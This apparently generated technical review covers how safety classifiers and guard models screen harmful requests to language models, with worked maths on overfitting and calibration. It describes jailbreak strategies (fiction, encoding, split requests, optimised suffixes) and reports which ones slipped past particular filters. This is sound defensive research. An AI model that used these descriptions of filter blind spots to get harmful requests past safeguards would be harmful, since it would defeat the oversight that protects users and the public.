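# Uncertainty and overfitting in safety classifiers trained on few red-team examples

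## How harmful requests are screened, and why labelled attacks are scarce

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, is harmful under a stated policy. Companies that offer products built on large language models run such classifiers to back up the language model's own training to refuse. Jailbreaks, requests worded to get round that training, succeed often enough that developers want a separate check. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call this check a guardrail and define it as a function that returns "allow" or "block", either before the request reaches the language model or after the model has written its reply. If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal.

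Developers train safety classifiers on labelled examples. Benign examples are easy to collect, but harmful ones come largely from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. A red-team example is a request that a person or program wrote to draw harmful output from a model, labelled "harmful". Such examples are few and often resemble one another, so a classifier can fit all of them and still give a confident, wrong probability to the next attack. Most statistical remedies replace the single fitted classifier with many plausible ones and use their disagreement as a warning. No published study appears to compare the main Bayesian versions of this idea on classifiers trained on small red-team sets. The available evidence comes from studies of whether existing safety classifiers give well-calibrated probabilities, from work on Bayesian training with other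 small datasets, and from combinations of classifiers that companies have deployed or researchers have proposed.

### One request through the filter

Take the question "Which household cleaners should never be mixed?" Most people who ask it want to stay safe, and a few want a recipe. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter simple enough to follow by hand. An embedding model with 33 million parameters turns the text into a list of 384 numbers, $x$, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the plainest version of the filter, a logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

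$z = w^T x + b$

The result $z$ is the logit, the classifier's score before it becomes a probability. With two classes it equals the logarithm of the odds that the request is harmful. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of −2 gives 0.12 and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. The last step compares $p$ with a threshold. Ahmed and colleagues set theirs at 0.25, which corresponds to a logit of about −1.1, and the filter blocks anything at or above it. Suppose the question about cleaners gets a logit of −2. Its probability is 0.12 and it passes. The same question inside a story about a poisoner might get 0.4, hence a probability of 0.60, and the filter would block it. (Both logits are invented for the illustration.)

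### What developers train

Safety classifiers in current use differ mainly in how much of the model changes during training. In the filter just described, the embedding model stays fixed, and training sets only the logistic regression's 384 weights and one constant. Other small text classifiers replace the logistic regression with decision trees, or retrain the embedding model as well.

A guard model is larger. It is a language model that developers fine-tune into a safety classifier and run beside the system it protects. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. One adds a small layer, called a classification head, that outputs one logit for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The other has the model generate its verdict as a word. The widely used open guard models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers fine-tuned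 them on roughly 10,000 to 87,000 examples.

Fine-tuning can change every parameter, but a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is common. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train an addition to it, so that the layer computes with

$W + BA$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses the rank $r$, which is small. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and training starts from the unaltered model. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA adjusts 4096 × 8 in $B$ and 8 × 4096 in $A$, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A whole model has many such matrices. Alderete and colleagues trained 8.1 million LoRA parameters in a model where full fine-tuning changed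 396 million. Even the smaller number is far larger than the number of attacks in any red-team collection.

A probe is a small classifier, often the same logistic regression as above, that needs no second language model because its input is the protected model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes while processing the request. If the activations form a list of 4096 numbers, a linear probe has 4097 parameters. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give an illustrative figure for a probe's extra computation of 0.1% of the protected model's own, against about 25% for the largest separate classifier in their comparison. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier about 2% of the protected model's size. However, the attackers who produced the test data were not targeting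 the probes, so the comparison does not show how well probes work against attackers who are.

Developers also chain these designs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system for Claude models in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to stronger classifiers.

### Scoring a classifier

Training usually adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the log loss. The loss for each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, and the log loss is the average over all examples. If the classifier gives a harmful request a 0.95 probability of being harmful, the loss for that example is 0.05. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.05 it is 3.0, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh dozens of good predictions.

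A classifier can have a low loss on the examples used to fit it and still do badly on new ones, so developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate or the threshold, and keep the test set out of both steps so that it can provide the final estimate. The division is easy to get wrong. Alderete and colleagues found that in Aegis 2.0, a public set of 33,416 rows with human labels, 219 of the 1,964 test rows shared a prompt with the training rows. A classifier that had only memorised its training data would have scored well on most of these, so the researchers removed them before testing.

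A classifier can flag a benign request (a false alarm) or fail to flag a harmful one (a miss). Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but adds false alarms. The number of false alarms added for each miss avoided depends on the traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of production traffic. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a million benign requests produce 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic reports that its system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month, which is equivalent to 500 per million. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two errors. In ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts of which 7.3% are toxic, a program that always answers "safe" is right 92.7% of the time but misses every toxic prompt.

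Even a clean test set overstates how well a classifier will perform in use if it comes from the same source as the training data. Safety classifiers normally face distribution shift, a difference between the requests seen in training and those met in use, because attackers choose what to send. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on linear probes with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. Alderete and colleagues saw a steeper fall in small guard models. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of benign prompts passed, on which guessing would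 score 50%. Their trained models scored 78% to 85% on Aegis 2.0 and 55% to 70% on WildJailbreak, a synthetic set built partly from disguised requests.

### Why labelled attacks are scarce

Attempted attacks are fairly easy to collect. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 master's students spent two hours each attacking a model and produced 1,364 conversations, which then had to be annotated with the techniques they contained. Successful attacks are much harder to collect. The red-teamers in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) made over 3,000 attempts and found six viable attacks. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against the newer system and found one high-risk vulnerability. A failed attempt is still a harmful request and can be labelled as one in a training set. But the most useful examples are those that got past the existing defences, and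 each one takes more hours to find as the defences improve.

Labelling takes expertise too. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) had two AI safety experts review prompts independently and required unanimous agreement for anything borderline or harmful. They also note that the moral and legal lines between benign and harmful vary across cultures, jurisdictions and periods, so a correct label can become wrong when policy changes. Labels can conflict even within one dataset. In Aegis 2.0, 34 of the 219 duplicated test prompts had one label in the training file and the other in the test file.

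Dangerous subject matter also makes labelled attacks harder to collect. A reviewer needs to know some biology to judge whether a request about a pathogen is dangerous, and a file of working attacks on that topic is hazardous to share. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers for biological-weapons requests on about 70,000 prompts written by language models, half of them harmful. They put all of the roughly 2,500 inputs from human red-teamers into the test set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps its attacks secret for a different reason, which is to prevent developers from tuning their systems to them.

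Attacks also change, and data collected before a technique appears can hardly represent it. Further testing of Anthropic's first generation of classifiers found two categories of attack that still worked. In one, attackers scattered a harmful request in innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer.

The public datasets vary widely in size. Fomin's experiments used 400 prompts from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. Aegis 2.0 has 33,416 rows, including benign ones, and WildJailbreak has about 262,000 samples. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) released 114,000 jailbreak prompts, but they are less varied than the total suggests because they come from only 125 seed requests and 912 ways of transforming them (125 × 912 = 114,000).

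### Why the strategy counts for more than the example

An attack strategy is a family of red-team examples that share one way of disguising or framing the request. Some strategies wrap the request in fiction or role-play. Others encode or translate it, break it into parts, append a string found by an optimisation program, or approach the topic gradually over several turns. The number of strategies depends on how finely one divides them. The MLCommons benchmark has eight categories, and *GLiGuard* (2026), a safety classifier, distinguishes 11 strategies.

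Now suppose a developer has 2,000 red-team examples, 400 from each of five strategies. The 400 share a disguise. After the first few dozen, another one may add a new topic under the same disguise, but it adds very little about disguises the developer has not met. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in few villages, and they have a formula for the effective sample size:

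$n_{eff} = n / (1 + (m - 1)\rho)$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $m$ the number per group, and $\rho$ the correlation between two members of the same group. The 2,000 examples are equivalent to 2,000 independent examples if $\rho = 0$, and to five if $\rho = 1$.

Fomin's results allow a rough guess at the value in between. Six of his datasets contain only malicious prompts. When he held each out in turn, his probe detected 43% of the prompts in one and 99% in another, with the other four spread between. That variation corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.22, which makes the 2,000 examples equivalent to about 22.5 independent ones. Another 2,000 from the same five strategies would raise the figure to 22.6, while spreading the original 2,000 over ten strategies would double it to about 45. These estimates are rough because they rest on six datasets, a dataset is not quite a strategy, and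 the formula covers only how precisely the examples pin down an average detection rate, which is just part of what a classifier learns from them. Even so, spreading examples over more strategies very likely helps more than collecting more from the same ones.

All 13,000 harmful prompts used to train the Reflex-Guard filter came from one red-team collection. Ahmed and colleagues tested the decision-tree version of the filter on three kinds of attack. It caught all 60 prompts with machine-made suffixes, giving them an average probability of harm of 0.79. It also caught all 100 encoded prompts, but only because the researchers had written a decoding step for that trick; without the step, it caught 7%. It missed all 60 prompts that hid the request inside a harmless-looking structure, giving them an average probability of 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 would have caught them all, but nobody could have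 known to choose it without examples of that strategy.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), defences that adapt to newly observed jailbreaks tended to get better at blocking a strategy as they received more examples of it. Fine-tuning a guard model gave the largest reduction in successful attacks of the kinds already observed. It also worked best against variants of those attacks, though a variant is an easier test than an entirely new strategy.

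*AttentionSwitch* (2026), however, describes a defence that barely benefited from training on disguised attacks. It adjusts the protected model's own attention heads instead of adding a separate classifier. Trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, against 96.6% after training on three families of attacks. Plausibly, the language model could already recognise disguised harmful requests and needed only a little training to reject them. If so, the number of strategies in the training set limits a classifier most when it has to learn about disguises from that set alone, as a small filter on top of a general-purpose embedding does.

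## Overfitting when there are few attacks to learn from

A classifier overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples and so performs worse on new ones. More exactly, classifier A overfits if some classifier B of the same design has a higher loss on the training examples but a lower average loss on the requests that arrive in use. A gap between training and test scores is not enough to show overfitting, since nearly every classifier does a little better on examples it has already seen. A classifier can also overfit by one measure, such as log loss, without overfitting by another, such as accuracy.

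"Overfitting" can refer to three different faults. A classifier can memorise individual examples, or it can rely on a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to accompany the attacks in the training set but does not make a request harmful. It can also become increasingly confident while its accuracy stays flat. A remedy for one fault often does not help with the others.

### Memorised examples

The usual sign of memorisation is that a detector does well on public prompts and badly on new ones. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the open detector protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful and benign requests. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, and zero means that the detector caught nothing.) *GuardNet* attributes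 the low score to memorisation, but protectai-v2 could have failed this test without having memorised anything. It is a detector for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads, while the JailbreakBench requests ask for harmful things openly. Fomin found that it caught none of the plainly harmful requests in his collection either.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones, while the gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the training data included public test prompts, but he does not show it, and the two sets differ in other ways. Many of the new attacks are disguised as business or research requests,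 and about 500 of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the new ones. A program that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points without any memorisation.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a more direct check on one guard model whose training data overlapped with one category of a public attack set. The model caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category. Excluding the category lowered its overall detection rate from 80.6% to 78.4%. This test is rough because it also removes one family of attacks, but it suggests that memorisation can inflate a score by much less than the dramatic collapses imply.

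### Shortcuts

A classifier that uses a shortcut generalises on the wrong basis. Suppose red-teamers wrote most of the harmful examples as fiction, and the benign examples were ordinary customer questions. A classifier that flags fiction will do well on new examples from both sources, but it will also flag novelists' harmless requests and miss a harmful request written as a business memo.

Public datasets make it easy for a classifier to learn shortcuts. In Fomin's main comparison, 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so anything that identifies one of them also reveals the label. A logistic regression on a language model's activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time. To look for shortcuts, Fomin converted the activations into more interpretable features and checked how each feature's weight changed when he removed one dataset from training. He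 called a feature a shortcut if some removal at least halved its weight. By that definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in one language model and 44% in another. The 28% would be 14% with a stricter cutoff and 56% with a looser one.

Shortcuts are difficult to remove. When Fomin disabled the 14 he had found in the first model, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features carried the same information. He then removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack.

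Mariaccia and colleagues found what looks like the same fault in detectors already on the market. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard recognised some elaborate jailbreaks but missed nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. LLM Guard caught at most 3.3% in any of 11 categories of harm. Both caught none of the requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 caught all of them when simply instructed to separate harmful requests from benign ones. The two detectors also failed on simple re-encodings of harmful requests, which are jailbreaks, so being designed to look for jailbreaks and not harmful topics would not fully explain their failures.

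### Confidence that outgrows accuracy

Growing overconfidence follows from the log loss itself, and a classifier with a single weight is enough to show it. Suppose that a marker separates the training set perfectly: every harmful request has it and no benign request does. Let $x$ be 1 for a request with the marker and −1 for a request without it, and let the logit be $z = wx$. Every training example then has the same loss:

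$\ln(1 + e^{-w})$

The slope of this curve is $-1/(1 + e^{w})$, which approaches zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. A larger weight always gives a lower training loss, so there is no best weight at which training would settle.

Now suppose that 10% of the marked requests in use are benign. The average loss on marked requests is

$0.9 \ln(1 + e^{-z}) + 0.1 \ln(1 + e^{z})$

| Logit for marked requests | Stated probability of harm | Training loss | Loss in use | Accuracy in use |
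|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 90% |

The loss in use is lowest at a logit of about 2.2, where the predicted probability matches the real frequency. Past that point, each extra unit of logit adds up to 0.1 to the loss. At a logit of 10, the loss has tripled, and the classifier gives marked requests a nearly 100% probability of being attacks, even though one in ten is benign. Accuracy stays at 90% because the classifier flags every marked request at any positive logit, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

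The same thing happens in real classifiers, which have many weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some linear classifier separates the training set perfectly, gradient descent on the log loss makes the weights grow without limit. The growth is slow: the logits of the training examples closest to the boundary increase roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising a logit from 2.2 to 10 takes about 2,400 times as many steps ($e^{7.8}$). The proof covers plain gradient descent, and the adaptive optimisers common in language model training may reach large logits in fewer steps.

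Small training sets make perfect separation of the classes likely. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters can separate 4,097 examples even with random labels, unless some examples coincide or line up in special ways. Few red-team collections contain enough distinct attacks to prevent this.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the pattern in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, the classifier's log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so it became overconfident even as its accuracy improved. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) gives the same explanation as the one-weight example. Both studies used images, but the argument concerns the loss function and should apply to any safety classifier that can separate its training set. Overconfidence matters in safety classifiers because operators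 use the probability to set thresholds and to decide which requests need a stronger check.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually check for overfitting by measuring loss on a random part of their data held out from training. This fails in the one-weight example because the held-out data come from the same collection, in which every marked request is harmful, so the loss on them keeps falling along with the training loss. A developer who used the held-out loss to choose the weight would prefer 10 to 2.2.

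Suppose the developer with 400 examples from each of five attack strategies puts a random fifth of them in the test set. That leaves about 320 examples of each strategy in training and about 80 in the test. A classifier that has learned only one marker per strategy will catch all 400 test attacks. If the developer instead trains on four strategies and tests on the fifth, the classifier finds none of the markers it learned, gives these requests a negative logit and misses them all. The log loss also measures how confident the misses are. It is 2.3 per request at a logit of −2.2 and 10 at a logit of −10. Repeating the test with each strategy left out in turn gives five detection rates. The developer should look at each one, because a good average can hide a strategy that the classifier misses entirely.

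Fomin held out datasets rather than strategies, but his results suggest how much a random split can overestimate performance. Across four language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on held-out datasets than on random splits. For six datasets that come with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. Random-split scores also didn't predict which probe would fail on which dataset. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-2B both had an AUC above 0.99 on random splits, but on one unseen dataset the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks and the Qwen probe detected none.

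If all the strategies come from one source, a classifier tested on a held-out strategy can still rely on that source's quirks, so it is better to hold out the source as well. Splitting by strategy mainly tests for missed attacks. Testing for false alarms requires benign requests with the same markers as the attacks, such as harmless fiction. With only five strategies, the average detection rate is also very uncertain. Fomin adds that holding out data measures performance on a fixed set of unfamiliar prompts, which is easier than facing attackers who adapt to the classifier.

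### Adapting to one example per strategy

For *Rapid Response*, the 2024 study of defences that adapt to newly observed jailbreaks, the researchers used six jailbreak strategies and gave each defence 1, 5 or 25 successful examples per strategy. They then had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, make 1,000 attempts per strategy to write further attacks in the same style with other harmful goals. The guard model was Llama-Guard-2-8B, and it screened requests to three different language models. The five defences were:

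- fine-tuning the guard model with LoRA at rank 8, for one pass through the data, on 5,000 to 6,000 observed and generated attacks and an equal number of benign prompts
- training a logistic regression on text embeddings of the attacks and benign prompts
- showing the guard model the five known attacks most similar to each new request
- having a language model write text-matching rules (regular expressions) that block the known attacks
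- having a language model write a cautionary addition to the user's prompt.

A defence can always block more attacks by refusing more of everything. To rule this out for the fine-tuned guard model, the researchers used the training data to set its threshold so that the system refused the same share of benign prompts as before. On test prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, every defence refused somewhat more than the original system, and the fine-tuned guard model had the smallest increase.

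Fine-tuning on one observed example per strategy reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The text-matching rules also cut the success rate of the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the variants than fine-tuning did. One would expect this if the rules and the classifier relied more on surface features of the examples.

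A side experiment gives cleaner evidence about overfitting because the researchers varied the number of generated attacks but kept the training set the same size by repeating examples. With no generated attacks, the guard model trained repeatedly on the same single example of each strategy, and 12% of test attacks succeeded. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. The amount of training was the same, so the improvement must have come from variety. The quality of the generated attacks also mattered, though less consistently. Going from the weakest to the strongest generator cut the success rate by about 40%, but in between, a stronger generator sometimes did worse than a weaker one.

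These results are impressive for six observed attacks, but every strategy in the test also appeared in the training data. The researchers measured how many attacks succeeded, but did not test attackers who knew about the defence or check whether the guard model's probabilities were accurate.

### Retraining as attacks change

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to detect jailbreaks, using only the first month of data, and did not update it afterward. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

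They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on the past week's prompts as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on correct human labels did no better, even though training on its own verdicts could have reinforced the detector's mistakes. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the attacks changing slowly enough that the detector could label nearly all of each week's attacks correctly from their similarity to earlier ones.

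The method stops working when that condition is not met. With only one week of human-labelled data to start from, the self-labelling detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that never retrained. A detector retrained on human labels still caught 99.8%. Against two families of machine-made attacks absent from the data, the self-labelling detector caught only 9% and 12% of prompts. A separate monitor, which tests whether a suspected jailbreak also gets the model to answer other harmful questions, caught 40% and 59%.

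The benchmark probably makes adaptation look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks use one of 76 templates, each combined with a different harmful question. Popular templates recur, so many of the later attacks repeat a template the detector has already seen. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not try to evade the detector. Weekly retraining seems good for keeping up with attacks that spread gradually, but it offers little protection on the day a new strategy appears.

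### Remedies that keep a single classifier

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. In the one-weight example, the total becomes

$\ln(1 + e^{-w}) + (\lambda/2) w^2$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This total does have a minimum, and with $\lambda$ at about 0.045 it falls at 2.2, exactly where it should. But a developer could only know to choose 0.045 from data in which some marked requests are benign, and a random split of the training set would favour no penalty at all. Weight decay assumes that smaller weights are more plausible (in Bayesian terms, it is a prior) and that the developer has representative data for choosing the penalty. Guo and colleagues found that more weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy. It does much less about shortcuts, because it shrinks a misleading marker's weight without putting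 a better feature in its place. Fomin's probes already had such a penalty, and they still did much worse on unseen datasets. He also tried seven methods designed for differences between data sources, and the best of them raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 points.

Early stopping ends training when the validation loss starts to rise. The weight in the example passes 2.2 on its way to 10, so stopping at 2.2 would give the right probability. This assumes that the validation set resembles future requests. With a random split, the validation loss never rises, so training never stops. A validation set made of held-out strategies would be more useful, but it takes scarce strategies away from training. Early stopping can also reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the lowest validation loss and the lowest validation error occurred at different points in training, and Soudry and colleagues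 show why a classifier's boundary can keep improving even as its validation loss rises.

Synthetic data has the strongest support of the four, mainly from *Rapid Response*. Using it assumes that the generator can produce the kind of variation attackers will use and that the labels are correct. Neither is guaranteed, and *Rapid Response* reports that many generated attacks failed to follow the original strategy or to ask for the intended harm. Adding attacks also won't remove a shortcut if they all carry the same marker. The developer needs benign requests with the marker as well, and their proportion matters. If one in ten marked training examples is benign, a classifier with a separate constant term will settle on a logit of 2.2 for marked requests. If half are benign, it will settle on 0 and treat the marker as uninformative, which gives the wrong probability when 90% of marked requests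 in deployment are harmful.

Training fewer parameters, for example with LoRA or a probe, limits how much a classifier can memorise. This approach relies on the frozen part of the model already representing the difference between harmful and benign requests. The evidence on whether it helps with new attacks is mixed. In Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.912, against 0.841 for a small neural network with many more parameters. Piet and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they trained only a classification head on a frozen language model. Without retraining, the head caught 96.4% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 98.0% (with a margin of error of 2 points) for full fine-tuning. After retraining on self-assigned labels, the head's detection rate fell to 95.6%, while the fully fine-tuned model's rose to 99.8%. A classifier with few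 parameters can also still be overconfident, as the one-parameter classifier in the worked example is.

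## Calibration and how guard models measure up

A safety classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the requests to which it gives a 0.8 probability of harm should be harmful. Researchers measure calibration over groups of requests because a single request can't show whether 0.8 was right. The same classifier can be well calibrated on one group and badly on another.

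Most studies of guard models look at the confidence of the verdict instead of the probability of harm. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1 - p$, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. A request with a 0.1 probability of harm gets the verdict "safe" with confidence 0.9. Calibration then requires, for every level of confidence $c$,

$P(\text{verdict is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$

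Many guard models output one of two words, such as "safe" or "unsafe", rather than a probability. Researchers convert the model's logits for those two words into probabilities that sum to 1.

Calibration differs from accuracy. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that gives every request a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident is accurate but overconfident.

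Calibration also differs from the ability to rank errors, which means giving wrong verdicts lower confidence than correct ones. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.90 is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a human reviewer find its mistakes. If it instead had a confidence of 0.99 whenever it was right and 0.98 whenever it was wrong, it would be overconfident, but a reviewer who started with the least confident verdicts would find every mistake before reaching a correct verdict.

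### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ verdicts:

$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \, |acc_m - conf_m|$

Here is an invented example with 200 requests:

| Confidence | Requests | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
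|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.98 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.105, or 10.5%. Two thirds of it comes from the top bin, which holds half of the requests.

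The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability of harm and the label $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign:

$Brier = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$

A harmful request adds 0.0025 to the Brier score's sum if the classifier gave it a 0.95 probability of being harmful, and 0.9025 if it gave it 0.05. No mistake can add more than 1, whereas the log loss has no upper limit. The Brier score also depends on how well the classifier separates the classes. The classifier that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25, so a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

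On small test sets, ECE comes out too high for a well-calibrated classifier. If 20 verdicts have a confidence of 0.8, one expects 16 to be correct, but chance will often produce 14 or 18. Both count as a gap of 0.1, and because ECE uses absolute values, the two don't cancel. With 200 requests spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of about 7%. With 2,000 requests, it would show about 2%. (The bias is smaller when most verdicts are nearly certain, as they often are with guard models.)

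Using fewer bins reduces this error but can hide real miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same wide bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the best number of bins from upper bounds on the bias. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size.

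A low ECE can also hide dangerous mistakes if attacks are rare in the test set. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested prompt injection detectors on 60 documents containing a hidden harmful instruction and 778 without one. One of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detectors had an ECE of 0.062, which looks good. But on the 60 attacks alone, it gave an average probability of an attack of only about 0.09, for an average error of 0.907. In a test set of $N$ documents, each missed attack can add at most $1/N$ to the ECE, so the misses have little effect among hundreds of correct "safe" verdicts. If only one document in 10,000 were an attack, missing it could add at most 0.0001. The 0.907 is not strictly a calibration error, because even a calibrated classifier gives some attacks a low probability, but it is more useful than the ECE to anyone relying on the detector to catch attacks.

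### Nine guard models from 2023 and 2024

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest study of guard model calibration, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets, using 15 bins to measure calibration. The models came out between December 2023 and July 2024, so they are now old. The six that can screen requests are three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI.

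WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, at 14.4%, and the first Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. On replies, the best of the nine models averaged 11.4%. Most of the models gave the majority of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, though the two Aegis-Guards were less extreme.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE on requests ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, and Llama Guard's from 9.0% to 68.1%. Part of this variation comes from the data. Two of the seven request datasets contain only harmful requests, so any uncertainty counts as error. One of these also includes requests for copyrighted text, which a guard model's policy may not cover, so a classifier that follows its policy perfectly can still look miscalibrated against the dataset's labels.

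Liu and colleagues also used 602 conversations in which attackers had disguised the requests. WildGuard scored an F1 of 92.8% on them but had an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence alone cannot explain an ECE that high. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of verdicts were wrong, and because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence cannot add more than the error rate to the ECE. Either WildGuard was often right with too little confidence, or the F1 and the ECE were calculated from different readings of its output. The result still shows that a high F1 does not guarantee usable probabilities.

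All six models were better calibrated on the replies in these conversations than on the disguised requests. Llama Guard 3, for example, had an ECE of 20.8% on replies and 46.2% on requests. The researchers suggest that a disguise changes the request more than it changes the harmful reply, which would make replies more similar to the guard model's training data.

Calibration problems persist in newer guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models tested. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, averaged 8.8%. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them under the labels "unsafe" and "safe". It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the logit, which assumes that harmful and benign texts are equally common. The model was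 trained on 40,000 examples, so its result is weak evidence about classifiers trained on small red-team sets.

Guard models that reason before giving a verdict can have a more basic problem, in that developers have almost no room to adjust their thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for text and images in which 99.8% of the probabilities were practically zero or one. When the researchers limited the false alarm rate to 1%, this guard kept about a tenth of its detection rate. A guard they trained to output only the label had an ECE of 4.3%.

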